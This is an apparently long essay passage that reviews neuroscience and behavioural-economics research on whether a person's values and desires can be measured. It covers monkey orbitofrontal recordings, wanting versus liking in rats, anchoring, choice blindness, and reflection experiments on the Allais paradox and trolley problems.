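The smoker's receipts could come from a woman who prefers to smoke or from one who has a strong craving but would rather not. Researchers could tell the two apart by measuring the value her brain gives to a packet of cigarettes separately from whatever else makes her buy it. That is possible only if the brain contains something that works as a value. The most direct evidence for this comes from monkeys choosing between drinks, because researchers can rarely record single cells in people.

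### Monkeys and juice

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, offered monkeys two juices in varying amounts and recorded from cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. In one example, the monkey preferred juice A but took juice B when there was enough of it, and was indifferent between one unit of A and 4.1 units of B. The researchers used ratios like this to put every offer on one scale, so in this example a unit of B counts as 1 and a unit of A as 4.1.

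They recorded 931 cells, and the activity of 505 of them (54%) varied with what was on offer. They found three types of response. An *offer value* cell follows the value of one particular juice, whichever juice the monkey takes. A *chosen value* cell follows the value of the juice it takes, and a *chosen juice* cell registers only which juice that is. For this monkey, the cells would track these quantities:

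| Offer | Offer value cell for B | Chosen value cell | Chosen juice cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of A or 2 of B | 2 | 4.1 | A |
| 1 of A or 6 of B | 6 | 6 | B |
| 3 of A or 6 of B | 6 | 12.3 | A |

The cells responded the same way whether A appeared on the left or right of the screen, so they were not just preparing an eye movement.

Other laboratories then added delay, effort and risk to the choices. *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, 2011) reviews this work and concludes that the region's main function is to compute values. In one experiment it describes, male monkeys gave up some of their juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and the activity of cells in the region tracked the value implied by the trade.

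Damage to the region also affects choice. Monkeys that have eaten their fill of one food normally switch to another, but they switch much less after losing this part of the brain. Patients with similar damage made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, more often than comparable people without the damage. No utility function can fit such choices.

Electrical stimulation is a more precise test than damage. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) reports that passing a weak current through the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys raised the value of individual offers and shifted choices in the direction the researchers had predicted. A stronger current made the choices more erratic. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes a later experiment in which weak stimulation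 disrupted the comparison between offers but left the offer values unchanged.

*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* reports that switching off the middle part of the region made no difference to choices, though reviewers doubted that there was enough evidence that the inactivation had worked. Even if it had, the result would do little to challenge Padoa-Schioppa and Cai's account, which places the values further to the side. The lesion studies they cite also found that damage to the middle part left choices intact.

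The recordings are good evidence that activity in a monkey's brain varies with how much the monkey values the drinks. But the researchers got the figure of 4.1 from the monkey's choices. Without those choices, they could not have said which cells tracked value or what a given firing rate meant.

### The case against value neurons

Ten years after that review, the neuroscientists Hayden and Niv argued in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain may not normally compute values. They use "value" to mean a number for how much something is worth, on a scale that covers everything from oranges to free time. They accept that people can work out such numbers when they have to, but doubt that people usually do so before choosing.

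People can choose well without them. Someone looking for a flat could pick the cheapest, or compare the flats on price, then size, then location, and take the one that comes out best most often. When experimenters let people uncover information piece by piece, they tend to look at one feature across all the options before moving on to the next, which would be an odd way to add up each option's total worth.

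Hayden and Niv give the example of a swarm of bees choosing a new home. Possible sites differ in about twenty ways that matter to the bees, but a scout checks only three or four of them, and badly. If the site seems good enough, she signals its quality to the others. Scouts for different sites then compete for followers until one site wins. The swarm can usually choose without any bee knowing what a site is worth overall. Yet a scientist who recorded the scouts' signals would find that they correlated with the quality of the sites, and might conclude that they were the swarm's value signal.

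Hayden and Niv also object that nobody can measure value precisely enough to look for it. An animal may press the same button twice out of inertia, or choose whatever it has looked at longest. Different measures also rank the same options differently. For example, many people given bets like a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90 choose the safer one, but ask for more money to part with the riskier one. If the choice and the price both came from a single stored value, they should favour the same bet.

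Even with perfect instruments, it would be hard to show that brain cells encode value and not just preference. If a group of cells follows a monkey's preferences exactly, a scientist would need a case in which value and preference differ. Experimenters can change which snack a person picks by drawing attention to it, presumably without changing what the snack is worth. The activity of cells that encode value should stay the same during this manipulation, but activity in the orbitofrontal cortex changes. If value can differ from preference, however, it is unclear how anyone would measure value. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem", because there is no outside reference point against which to check the measurement.

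Hayden and Niv also interpret the recordings differently. In a 1999 experiment, cells responded weakly to a food when the alternative was better and strongly to the same food when the alternative was worse. That looks more like a ranking of the current pair than a measure of worth. Some cells in the region become more active as value rises, and others become less active. Most, according to Hayden and Niv, show no relation to value. If an experiment uses only a few juices, cells that encode the identity of each juice could appear by chance to encode value.

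They propose a test of whether cells encode amounts of value. If so, two cues that each signal 0.1 ml of juice should together produce about the same response as one cue that signals 0.2 ml. The combination would have to be new to the animal, because otherwise it could have learned the pair as a separate item. They knew of nobody who had run this test.

Their alternative is that animals learn what to do without learning what each option is worth. Suppose four actions lead to 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A learner that strengthens its tendency to take any action that turns out better than expected can end up with strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always picks a best action, but those strengths don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

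There is some evidence that people learn like this. In a 2015 experiment by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often, and separately which of two others lost less often. They then had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones. They tended to take the losing one, although it could only lose them something. This makes sense if they had learned to favour one option in each pair and carried the habit over, but not if they had learned what each option was worth. The smoker could likewise have learned, over years, a strong tendency to turn into the shop without her brain representing how much a packet is worth to her.

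### The replies

Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, had already answered the point about rankings. They found that cells encoding the value of one juice usually responded to it in the same way whichever juice was the alternative. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai suggest that the cells in the 1999 study were adjusting their firing to the range of values on offer. A cell can fire only so fast, but it has to encode very different values, because a person may choose between ice creams one day and cars the next. If a cell's firing can rise by 20 spikes a second, each unit of value can add 4 spikes a second when the offers run from 0 to 5, but only 2 when they run from 0 to 10. The same juice then produces a different response even though its value hasn't changed.

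Hayden and Niv know about this explanation, but they think a ranking is simpler and that most studies have found responses that depend on the alternatives. Part of the disagreement is about which experiments are typical. The stimulation results are harder for Hayden and Niv to explain, because they show that activity in the region affects choice. They could still say that the current changed what the monkeys preferred, and that calling this a rise in value adds nothing.

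Shi, Ballesta and Padoa-Schioppa, in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, offer the most interesting reply, because they use value cells to answer a question that cannot be answered from choices alone. They studied two monkeys over 241 sessions, averaging 589 trials per session. The monkeys chose between two juices, offered either together or one after the other. When the juices were offered in sequence, the monkeys were biased towards the second.

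The monkeys may have valued a juice more when it came second, or they may have valued it the same and made an error when comparing the two. Their choices would be identical either way, so the researchers looked at the cells, including 183 offer value cells. The order of the juices made no difference to the offer values, and the bias appeared only at the stage of comparison. The monkeys also chose more erratically when the offers came in sequence, and this effect appeared earlier, as weaker offer value signals. A third effect, a bias towards whichever juice the monkey generally preferred, emerged late in the trial, shortly before the monkey moved its eyes.

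This is about as close as anyone has come to separating a value from a bias by looking inside the brain. Shi and colleagues took cells that earlier work had identified from ordinary choices and used them to measure value where the choices were ambiguous. Their conclusion that the biases reduced the value the monkeys got follows only if the offer value cells, and not the final choice, show what a juice is worth to the monkey. For juice this seems fair, as it is hard to see why a monkey should care about the order.

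The smoker's case could be harder. If the same method showed that seeing the shop affected only a later stage and not her value signal, that would support the view that the craving is a bias. But the shop might raise the value signal, so that it was high at six o'clock and low on Sunday. The scientist would then have two different readings from the same cells, and the smoker's sister would still have to decide which one to rely on.

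*Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2013) examined trials in which monkeys were nearly indifferent between two juice offers and sometimes chose one, sometimes the other. Their choices did not follow fluctuations in the activity of offer value cells. The variation came partly from a tendency to repeat the previous choice. If people are similar, the smoker may have valued the packet just as much on the two evenings when she walked past without buying it.

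### Planning and habit in the same signal

Muehlhauser hoped to find a person's true values in the brain's planning system. That would require reading the planning system separately from the system that stores values learned from past rewards. The standard test of these two systems in people is the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011 in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*.

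Seventeen people played about 200 rounds in a brain scanner. In each round, a player first picked one of two symbols. One symbol led to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time, and the other did the reverse. (The colours are illustrative.) On the coloured screen, the player picked again and either won money or didn't. The chances of winning changed slowly, so players could win more by continuing to learn.

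The revealing rounds are those in which a player wins after an unlikely transition. Suppose she picks the symbol that usually leads to pink, lands on blue, and wins. A learner that only stores how well things turned out will pick the same symbol again, because it has just paid off. A planner will switch, because the other symbol is the better way to reach blue. If the best option on blue now wins 60% of the time and the best on pink 40%, then for a planner the two first choices are worth:

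symbol that usually leads to blue: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54

symbol that usually leads to pink: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46

People used both stored values and planning. They were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, as stored values would predict, but the size of this effect depended on whether the transition had been a common one, as planning would predict. Daw and colleagues then looked at the striatum, which many researchers had thought held the stored values. The prediction error signal there reflected both kinds of evaluation, and it reflected planning more strongly in people whose choices relied more on planning.

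So the task shows that people evaluate options in two ways, but it doesn't show that a scientist could measure each separately in the brain. The brain activity that Daw and colleagues measured already reflected a mix of planning and habit. Later work also complicates the behavioural evidence. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave participants fuller instructions and found that they played almost entirely as planners. They also showed that a planner who misunderstands the rules can look like someone acting partly from habit. An observer might then mistake the effects of a false belief about the game for a bad habit.

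### Wanting what was never liked

Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish *wanting* something from *liking* it, which people usually treat as the same. They measure liking in rats by facial expressions, since rats lick their lips at sugar and gape at bitter tastes. In a 1998 study by Berridge and Terry Robinson, rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the striatum would not eat and had to be fed by tube. But when the experimenters put sugar in their mouths, the rats made the usual expressions of enjoyment, so they still liked sugar even though they would not seek it out.

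Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) found the opposite, more surprising case in rats that had learned to associate one lever with sugar water and another with disgustingly salty water. The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever from the start. After injections that mimicked a lack of salt, they suddenly approached the salt lever too, and treated it much as they treated the sugar lever. The researchers also found heightened activity in circuits connected with dopamine, but only when the salt lever and the need for sodium came together.

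The sudden attraction to salt water is a problem for inferring desires from past enjoyment, because the rats had never enjoyed it before. But rats that lack sodium do like salt when they taste it, so the attraction was an accurate guide to what they were about to enjoy, and not quite a case of wanting without liking.

In a 2020 experiment, Shelley Warlow, Erin Naffziger and Berridge used light to activate cells in the central amygdala whenever a rat touched a metal rod that gave it an electric shock. The rats returned to the rod repeatedly and even climbed over a barrier to reach it. In the minimal sense of desire, they desired to touch the rod, but nothing in their behaviour suggests that they got any pleasure from it.

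The smoker might have a milder version of this condition by her eighth packet. A scan of the brain systems that drive her toward cigarettes could show strong wanting, while a scan that measured enjoyment could show very little enjoyment, and both could be correct.

### Predicting choices from people who aren't choosing

A brain signal that revealed a preference before anyone had chosen might seem to avoid the juice experiments' dependence on choices. *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences without Choices* (2014), by Alec Smith and Antonio Rangel, with Bernheim and Camerer, tested this approach. People in a scanner looked at pictures of snacks without being asked to choose any, and later chose between pairs of them. The researchers built a statistical model linking the earlier brain responses to the later choices, then used it to predict choices about snacks the model had not covered and choices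 by new groups of people. The predictions were accurate enough to show that the method can work.

This method could be useful where people have no opportunity to choose, as with a park that a city has not yet built. But the researchers still needed choices to build the model, and it detects the brain activity that goes with choosing something. If they had included the smoker and her cigarettes, they would have trained the model to classify her response to a packet as a preference, since she buys one most evenings.

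Some researchers use ratings instead. In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026), Zhang, Shen and colleagues aim to help people who cannot easily speak or type, such as those with motor neurone disease. Ten healthy volunteers wore 64-electrode caps and looked at images that an AI had generated from written descriptions. Each person completed 130 trials, pressing a button to say whether the image was satisfactory.

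The researchers trained several programs to predict the button press from brain activity between 2.3 and 0.3 seconds before it, a window chosen to exclude most of the activity involved in moving the finger. The best program was right 80.68% of the time. When they removed the electrodes at the front of the head, accuracy fell to 75.88%, a larger drop than for any other area. They then connected the program to image generators. If it classified a viewer as dissatisfied, a language model rewrote the description and the generator tried again. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, the share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 64.76% at the first attempt to 92.38%. Some of that gain may come from trying again, since the comparison is with the first attempt rather than with images rewritten as many times without any brain signal.

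A program that is right four times in five could be valuable for someone who can't press a button. But it can't be used to learn anything about the volunteers' preferences beyond what they had already reported, because the researchers treated those reports as correct and counted every disagreement as the program's error. They also asked for each rating twice and threw out the trials on which a person's two answers differed. This made the training data cleaner, but it removed the cases in which someone might have wanted a brain scan to settle the matter. The smoker's conflicting answers about cigarettes on Sunday and Monday, for example, would have been excluded.

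Shi and colleagues also began with choices, but they then used the cells to judge other choices and concluded that the monkeys had made mistakes. A decoder trained on the smoker's calm statements could likewise classify her purchases as mistakes, but training it on her purchases could reverse that result. The conclusion therefore depends on which training data someone chooses.

### What a mouse expects

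Beliefs might be easier to find than desires, since a scientist knows what is true in the experiment and can compare an animal's expectations with it. The largest study so far is by the International Brain Laboratory, a group of institutions that ran one task the same way across many laboratories. *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making* (Findling, Hubert and colleagues, 2025) analysed its recordings from 139 mice and 242 brain regions.

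A striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and a mouse got water if it turned a small wheel the right way to bring the pattern to the centre. The pattern appeared on one side 80% of the time for 20 to 100 trials, and then the more likely side switched without any signal. On some trials the pattern was too faint to see, so the mouse could only go by what it expected.

On those trials the mice were correct 58.7% of the time, which is better than chance and not far below the 61.1% achieved by a simulated player acting on the best possible estimate of the odds. The mice had therefore learned something about where the pattern was likely to be. In the pause before each trial, Findling and colleagues could read an estimate of those odds from activity in 73 of the 242 regions (about 30%). These included areas that control movement, areas involved in decisions, and even areas that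 handle the first stages of vision. With a second kind of recording added and a stricter statistical test, the figure was 24%.

Results like these can easily arise by coincidence, because recordings drift slowly as the electrodes shift and the odds change slowly too. The researchers therefore checked whether each recording matched the actual sequence of trials better than it matched made-up sequences. A mouse might also lean towards the side it expected, so the brain activity might reflect its posture. The researchers could estimate the odds from video of the mouse's body in 38% of the sessions they tested, but the brain activity still carried information about the variation in the odds that the video could not predict.

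The researchers had trained the decoder on what an ideal observer would believe after seeing the same patterns, not on anything the mice did, so they were able to discover that the mice used a different method. The mice's choices fitted better with an average of their own recent *actions*, in which each action counted somewhat under a fifth less than the one after it. This shortcut works well because a mouse that is usually right can learn where the pattern has been from which way it has turned. It is only about 1.9 percentage points less accurate than the ideal.

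The shortcut of averaging past actions misleads a mouse after a mistake. If the pattern is on the right and the mouse turns left, it hears a burst of noise and could work out that the pattern was on the right. An ideal observer would then expect the right side a little more, but a mouse that averages its actions expects the left a little more. The mice did worse after mistakes, as the shortcut predicts, and so did a simulated player that acted on the estimate decoded from their brains. The decoder could not have learned this flaw from its training target, because the target came from an ideal observer, which doesn't have it. The researchers used the brain data to correct their first idea of what the animals were computing.

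The signal fits a modest definition of belief, because it represents where the pattern will probably be and helps to explain what the mouse does. Findling and colleagues allow that some people would prefer to call it motor preparation in the movement areas and attention in the visual ones. They reply that the name matters less than the fact that the signal predicts choices when the pattern is invisible and depends on the last five or six actions rather than only the last one.

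The water reward creates another ambiguity. Correct turns to either side brought the same amount of water, so when a mouse gives the right side a probability of 0.8, turning the wheel that way on an invisible trial has an expected value of 0.8 of a reward. A signal for "the pattern is probably on the right" would therefore rise and fall with a signal for "that turn will probably bring water". The smoker's raffle ticket had the same problem, because her choice reflected only the product of a probability and a value.

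An experimenter can separate wanting from believing by changing the rewards. In *Localized and global representation of prior value, sensory evidence, and choice*, Ishizu, Nishimoto and colleagues (2024) had mice judge the pitch of tones, in blocks where one correct answer earned a larger reward than the other. Cells at the front of the brain combined the expected reward with the choice the mouse was making. In the auditory cortex, the researchers could decode the sound whatever reward the mice expected. Within a single trial, then, different regions seemed to handle the sound and the expected reward.

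The two studies used different senses and different tasks, and neither varied the odds and the rewards independently in the same animals. So they don't establish that expectations about the world reach the senses while expectations about reward do not. Until an experiment separates odds from rewards in this way, a scientist who finds one of these signals can't be sure whether it reflects what the mouse believes or what it stands to gain.

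### Careers and friendships

According to WashU Medicine, Padoa-Schioppa thinks people probably use the same brain circuit to choose a career or a spouse as they do to choose between drinks. He may be right, since Padoa-Schioppa and Cai cite imaging studies that found value signals in nearby regions when people weighed money against delay or, in hypothetical choices, the number of lives at risk against the chance of a rescue.

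Even if it is the same circuit, the method is hard to apply to decisions such as choosing a career. Shi and colleagues could work out what one juice was worth in terms of the other because the monkeys chose between them hundreds of times in a session, in amounts the researchers controlled, and drank what they chose. Most people choose a career only a few times, can't try the alternatives in a single afternoon, and may come to want different things because of the choice they made.

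Because the cells adjust to the range of values on offer, the same firing rate can mean one amount of value when a person is choosing ice cream and a far larger amount when she is choosing a car. A scientist therefore can't calibrate the cells on snacks and then use them to measure the value of a career. He could perhaps tell that she was more drawn to nursing than to teaching on the day of the scan, but not how much more nursing mattered to her than lunch.

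The method may not apply to friendship at all. Hayden and Niv point out that nobody needs a common scale to choose between an orange and a car, because a thirsty person wants the orange and a person with somewhere to go wants the car. Friends and jobs also meet very different needs, so a woman who turns down a job abroad because her oldest friend is ill may never have weighed the job against the friendship. None of these experimenters recorded anyone making a choice like hers.

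## Whether there is a settled desire to be found

A woman who turned down a job abroad because her oldest friend was ill may never have worked out how much the job was worth to her. If an economist asks her the next day what salary would have changed her mind, she will probably name a figure. That figure could reflect a preference she already had, or she could be making it up on the spot.

Researchers can't discover a desire that doesn't exist until they ask about it, so the empirical programme works only if people fairly often have settled desires already. Idealized reflection can work even if a person has no settled view today, as long as good reflection would give her one, and roughly the same one however she went about it. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions, though mostly on matters less serious than a friend's illness.

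### Prices and social security numbers

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. They then stated the most they would pay for it, knowing that either answer might commit them to a purchase. Although the digits were irrelevant to the products' value, students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 for the keyboard on average, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

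Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They seemed to know which item they preferred, but not how many dollars more it was worth to them. On Ariely and colleagues' account, a person starts with a range of acceptable prices, and an irrelevant influence, or *anchor*, determines where in the range her first answer falls. She then remembers that answer and keeps her later ones consistent with it.

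To rule out ignorance of the products as the explanation, the researchers played an unpleasant 30-second noise to 132 people, so that they knew exactly what they were pricing. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would do it for 50. When later asked to name their own price, the first group wanted 40 cents on average and the second 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The gap between the groups remained after nine rounds of pricing. Auctions with another 53 students didn't remove the effect either, because bids within each auction converged on a price that depended on the anchor.

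This is a problem for anyone who infers desires from choices. These people could pass economists' consistency tests, because someone who remembers her earlier answers can keep later ones in line with them. An economist could then construct a utility function for her, but that function would have been different if she had had a different social security number.

In another experiment, 90 students stated how much they would have to be paid to listen to noises lasting up to ten minutes, with their own social security numbers as anchors. Those with numbers below the median asked for $3.55 on average, and those above it asked for $5.76. The students then ranked the noise against ten other annoyances, such as just missing a bus or discovering they had bought spoiled milk. The anchor had no detectable effect on this ranking, however. The two groups apparently disliked the noise about equally, and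 only the price was arbitrary. So these results are evidence against inferring exact trade-offs from choices, but much weaker evidence against inferring which of two things a person prefers.

Sometimes people may not even have a settled view of whether they like or dislike something. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* reports studies in which people who had sampled an experience still had no prior sense of whether it was good or bad. The title refers to Tom's convincing his friends that whitewashing a fence was a treat.

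Other economists have had trouble finding anchoring effects this large. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported only weak effects on the prices of ordinary goods and gambles. Two years later, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that could have been due to chance.

A related result has replicated less well. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that when one option has more good features and more bad ones, people tend to choose it when asked to choose and reject it when asked to reject. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, repeated his eight problems with 1,026 people. Two gave similar results, two gave opposite results and four showed no effect, for an overall effect of almost zero. A reply, *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, argues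 that exact copies can mislead when the meaning of the materials has changed since the original study. That could easily be true of a holiday or a custody dispute described in 1993. But then the effect depends on details nobody had specified, so it is weaker evidence about preferences in general.

### Defending a choice one didn't make

In 2005 the psychologists Petter Johansson and Lars Hall, with two colleagues, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face they found more attractive. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected woman had.

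Johansson and Hall call this *choice blindness*, and they later found it in politics too. In a study published in 2013, they secretly altered voters' answers to a survey about issues in a Swedish election, then asked the voters to explain the altered answers. The voters noticed no more than 22% of the changes, and many argued for policies they had opposed a few minutes earlier.

These people may still have had preferences. Someone who misses a swap may have preferred the first face and then forgotten what it looked like. Choice blindness casts more doubt on the reasons people give than on their preferences. An observer who infers a person's desires from her explanations may be relying on something she has just invented. Idealized reflection has the same problem, since much of reflection consists of finding reasons for one option or another. If a person can produce equally convincing reasons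 for a choice she didn't make, having convincing reasons is weak evidence that she has found out what she wants.

The invented reasons may also change what she wants. In later work with the psychologist Nick Chater, Johansson and Hall found that people who had accepted the wrong face became more likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) connects this kind of change with anchoring, where an arbitrary influence can persist through a long series of decisions and look like a stable taste.

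### Preferences made to order

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when asked for them, rather than reporting a ranking they already hold. His evidence included pairs of bets that people rank one way when choosing between them and the opposite way when pricing them. He thought people give more weight to the size of the prize when naming a price, and more to the odds when choosing.

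Slovic claims that people often have no preference until they have to state one or make a choice. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler illustrated this idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic's claim still allows for some settled preferences, especially about familiar things.

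Chater goes further in his 2018 book *The Mind Is Flat*. He thinks that nobody has hidden beliefs and desires, and that the brain improvises each thought, using memories of earlier improvisations as precedents. One of his examples is Anna Karenina, who throws herself under a train in Tolstoy's novel. Readers can argue about whether she really wanted to die, but there is no answer beyond what Tolstoy wrote. Chater thinks the same would be true of a real Anna, and that if she had survived, a psychologist could have questioned her for years and got only more interpretations.

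If Chater is right, scientists have no hidden desire to find, and centuries of reflection would only add more improvisation. But the experiments fall well short of proving this, and the precedents he allows could do much of what we expect desires to do. Suppose a former smoker has refused cigarettes a thousand times, and her memory of this makes her refuse the next one, whoever she is with and however someone offers it. In the minimal sense, she has a lasting desire not to smoke, because she is disposed to bring that about. Chater's argument is less of a problem for Lewis, who never thought that each desire needed its own brain state, than for anyone who expects to find the desire stored in her brain as a separate item.

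### Arguing with people about gambles

Someone who believes in idealized reflection could accept that quick answers are often arbitrary, and say that this is why people should think harder. The longest-running test of whether thinking harder helps uses a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Imagine drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets, with these prizes in millions of dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
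|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, risky | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Second choice, safe | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second choice, risky | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people take the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. No utility function u allows this if people maximize expected utility. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so they cancel out, and the two choices imply:

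0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

0.11 × u(1) < 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0)

The statistician Leonard Savage made this choice when Allais presented him with a version of the puzzle. He later decided that he had made a mistake because, by the *independence* axiom, tickets that pay the same either way shouldn't affect the decision. Allais thought the choice was reasonable. In the first choice, the safe option guarantees a fortune, and a person might value that certainty for its own sake. In the second, she will probably win nothing anyway and may as well try for the bigger prize.

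In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of the puzzle, showed each of them the argument against their choice, and let them choose again. Breaking the axiom was still the most common response. The money was imaginary and the group was small, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) cites two larger recent studies with the same result.

In one of these, 147 people chose for real money, and 60 of them broke the axiom at first. After reading the opposing argument, 32 of the 60 switched to obeying it, but 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to breaking it, leaving 61 people who broke it. Nearly half the group changed their minds on reflection, yet they came no closer to agreement. Since each person read only the case against her own choice, her final answer may also have depended on which argument the experimenter gave her.

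Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a more encouraging result by a different method. They asked 110 people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, without telling them which gambles the rules would apply to. If a participant adopted a rule, the researchers might later use it to choose for her, with real money at stake. About 85% adopted each of six standard axioms. Only about 10% adopted the opposite rules, which the researchers included to catch people who would agree to anything.

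People who adopted an axiom broke it about as often as people who didn't. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people where their gambles conflicted with an axiom they had adopted, they changed the gambles to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, gave up the axiom in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards. For the independence axiom, however, people most often left the conflict as it was (47%), while they changed their gambles in 34% of cases and gave up the axiom in 16%.

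Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the same data one axiom at a time. Since some people may follow any rule they have agreed to, the reanalysis tested whether people corrected their gambles more often to fit an axiom than to fit its opposite. They did so for only two of the six axioms. One was *transitivity*, which forbids choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. The other was *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, by which someone who picks coffee from coffee, tea and juice should still pick coffee when the juice runs out.

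In a new sample of 451 people, Bayle and colleagues confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, but the effect was smaller. People who had adopted the axiom and then broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. Since 78% adopted the axiom and 51% adopted its opposite, at least 29% must have adopted both, and those people were not reflecting very carefully.

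The experiments' results may differ partly because the experiments prompted reflection in different ways. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Nielsen and Rehbeck's approach, which introduces the axioms in the abstract, with confronting people directly about their choices. Both are sensible ways to think about a gamble. Someone who defines desires by ideal reflection would need a reason to prefer one, and would also have to accept that neither gets people to agree about the independence axiom.

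Reflection seems to remove some kinds of incoherence, which supports the idea that people can recognise certain choices as errors. The results for the independence axiom are a problem for both programmes. An economist who treats every violation of an axiom as a mistake will attribute preferences to many people who reject those preferences after hearing the argument for them.

### Philosophers and runaway trolleys

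Professional philosophers might do better, since their work involves reflection. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested them on moral puzzles, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or whether to push a man in front of it to save the five. People who consider the pushing case first tend to judge diverting the trolley more harshly.

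In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as anyone else. The order also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. In a 2015 study, they made some people wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. This did not reduce the effects. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on the issue were no less affected.

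The effect on principles is still worrying for idealized reflection, even though the delay was much shorter than the centuries Christiano allows and a judgement about trolleys is not a desire. A philosopher who adopts a principle because of the order in which she happened to read two cases may use it to judge later cases, just as the students used their first price to set the later ones. More time would then make her views more consistent, but they would still depend on which case she read first.

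### Gut and head

The online supplement to *The Head, Heart, and Soul* reports experiments on whether ordinary people can reliably tell which of a person's conflicting impulses is authentic. In the main one, about 1,200 people considered cases in which someone's gut and head disagreed about whether to do something. In half of the cases the act was harmless, such as buying a sandwich. In the others it was wrong in some way, such as stealing the sandwich or taking a drug. Participants rated how far the person truly preferred to do it, on a scale where 4 meant no true preference.

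The average rating was 3.44 when gut feeling favoured the act and 3.18 when reasoning did, so people trusted gut feeling slightly more. Whether the act was wrong mattered about five times as much, with averages of 3.98 for harmless acts and 2.63 for wrong ones. People were also kinder to themselves than to others, since the average for wrong acts was 2.31 when they imagined being tempted themselves and 2.95 when they imagined somebody else being tempted.

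People's views on where true preferences come from also depended on whether the gut or the head favoured the wrong act. When the gut did, an estimated 51% said the head revealed the true preference, and 15% said the gut. When the head did, 46% said the gut and 15% said the head. Yet when the researchers asked another 200 people what *generally* reveals a true preference in moral decisions, 56% said gut instinct, 30% said careful thought, and fewer than 12% said whatever is good or right.

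So people who say that the smoker really wants to quit may say it mainly because they think she should. This is a problem for defenders of idealized reflection who appeal to the common feeling that our informed wishes are more truly our own than our cravings. It is equally a problem for researchers who test a program for inferring desires by checking whether it agrees with human judges, as Evans and colleagues did with Alice and Beth. The program could agree with the judges because its assumptions match their view of how people ought to live.

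### What could still be stable

Choices that vary with the situation can come from a desire that doesn't. We have already seen one possible mechanism in the monkeys, whose cells respond differently to the same juice when the range of offers changes. An anchor might work in a similar way, by pulling a person's answer away from a fixed price that she has in mind:

stated price = (1 − w) × true price + w × anchor

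Here w is the strength of the pull. In the experiment with the 30-second noise, anchors of 10 and 50 cents led to prices of about 40 and 60 cents. Raising the anchor by 40 cents raised the price by 20 cents, so w is 0.5. The true price is then 70 cents, because half of 70 plus half of 10 is 40, and half of 70 plus half of 50 is 60. If this is how anchoring works, an observer can subtract its effect and recover a stable desire from the unstable answers.

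Ariely and colleagues also had a group with no anchor, which should have asked for about 70 cents but asked for 44. A defender could reply that other things influenced this group, such as the list of possible prices on the screen, and add a term for that to the formula. With enough terms the formula will fit, but each version may give a different true price, and researchers can't tell from the asking prices alone which is right. The reply is therefore strongest when they have independent evidence of the process, as they do for the monkeys' cells.

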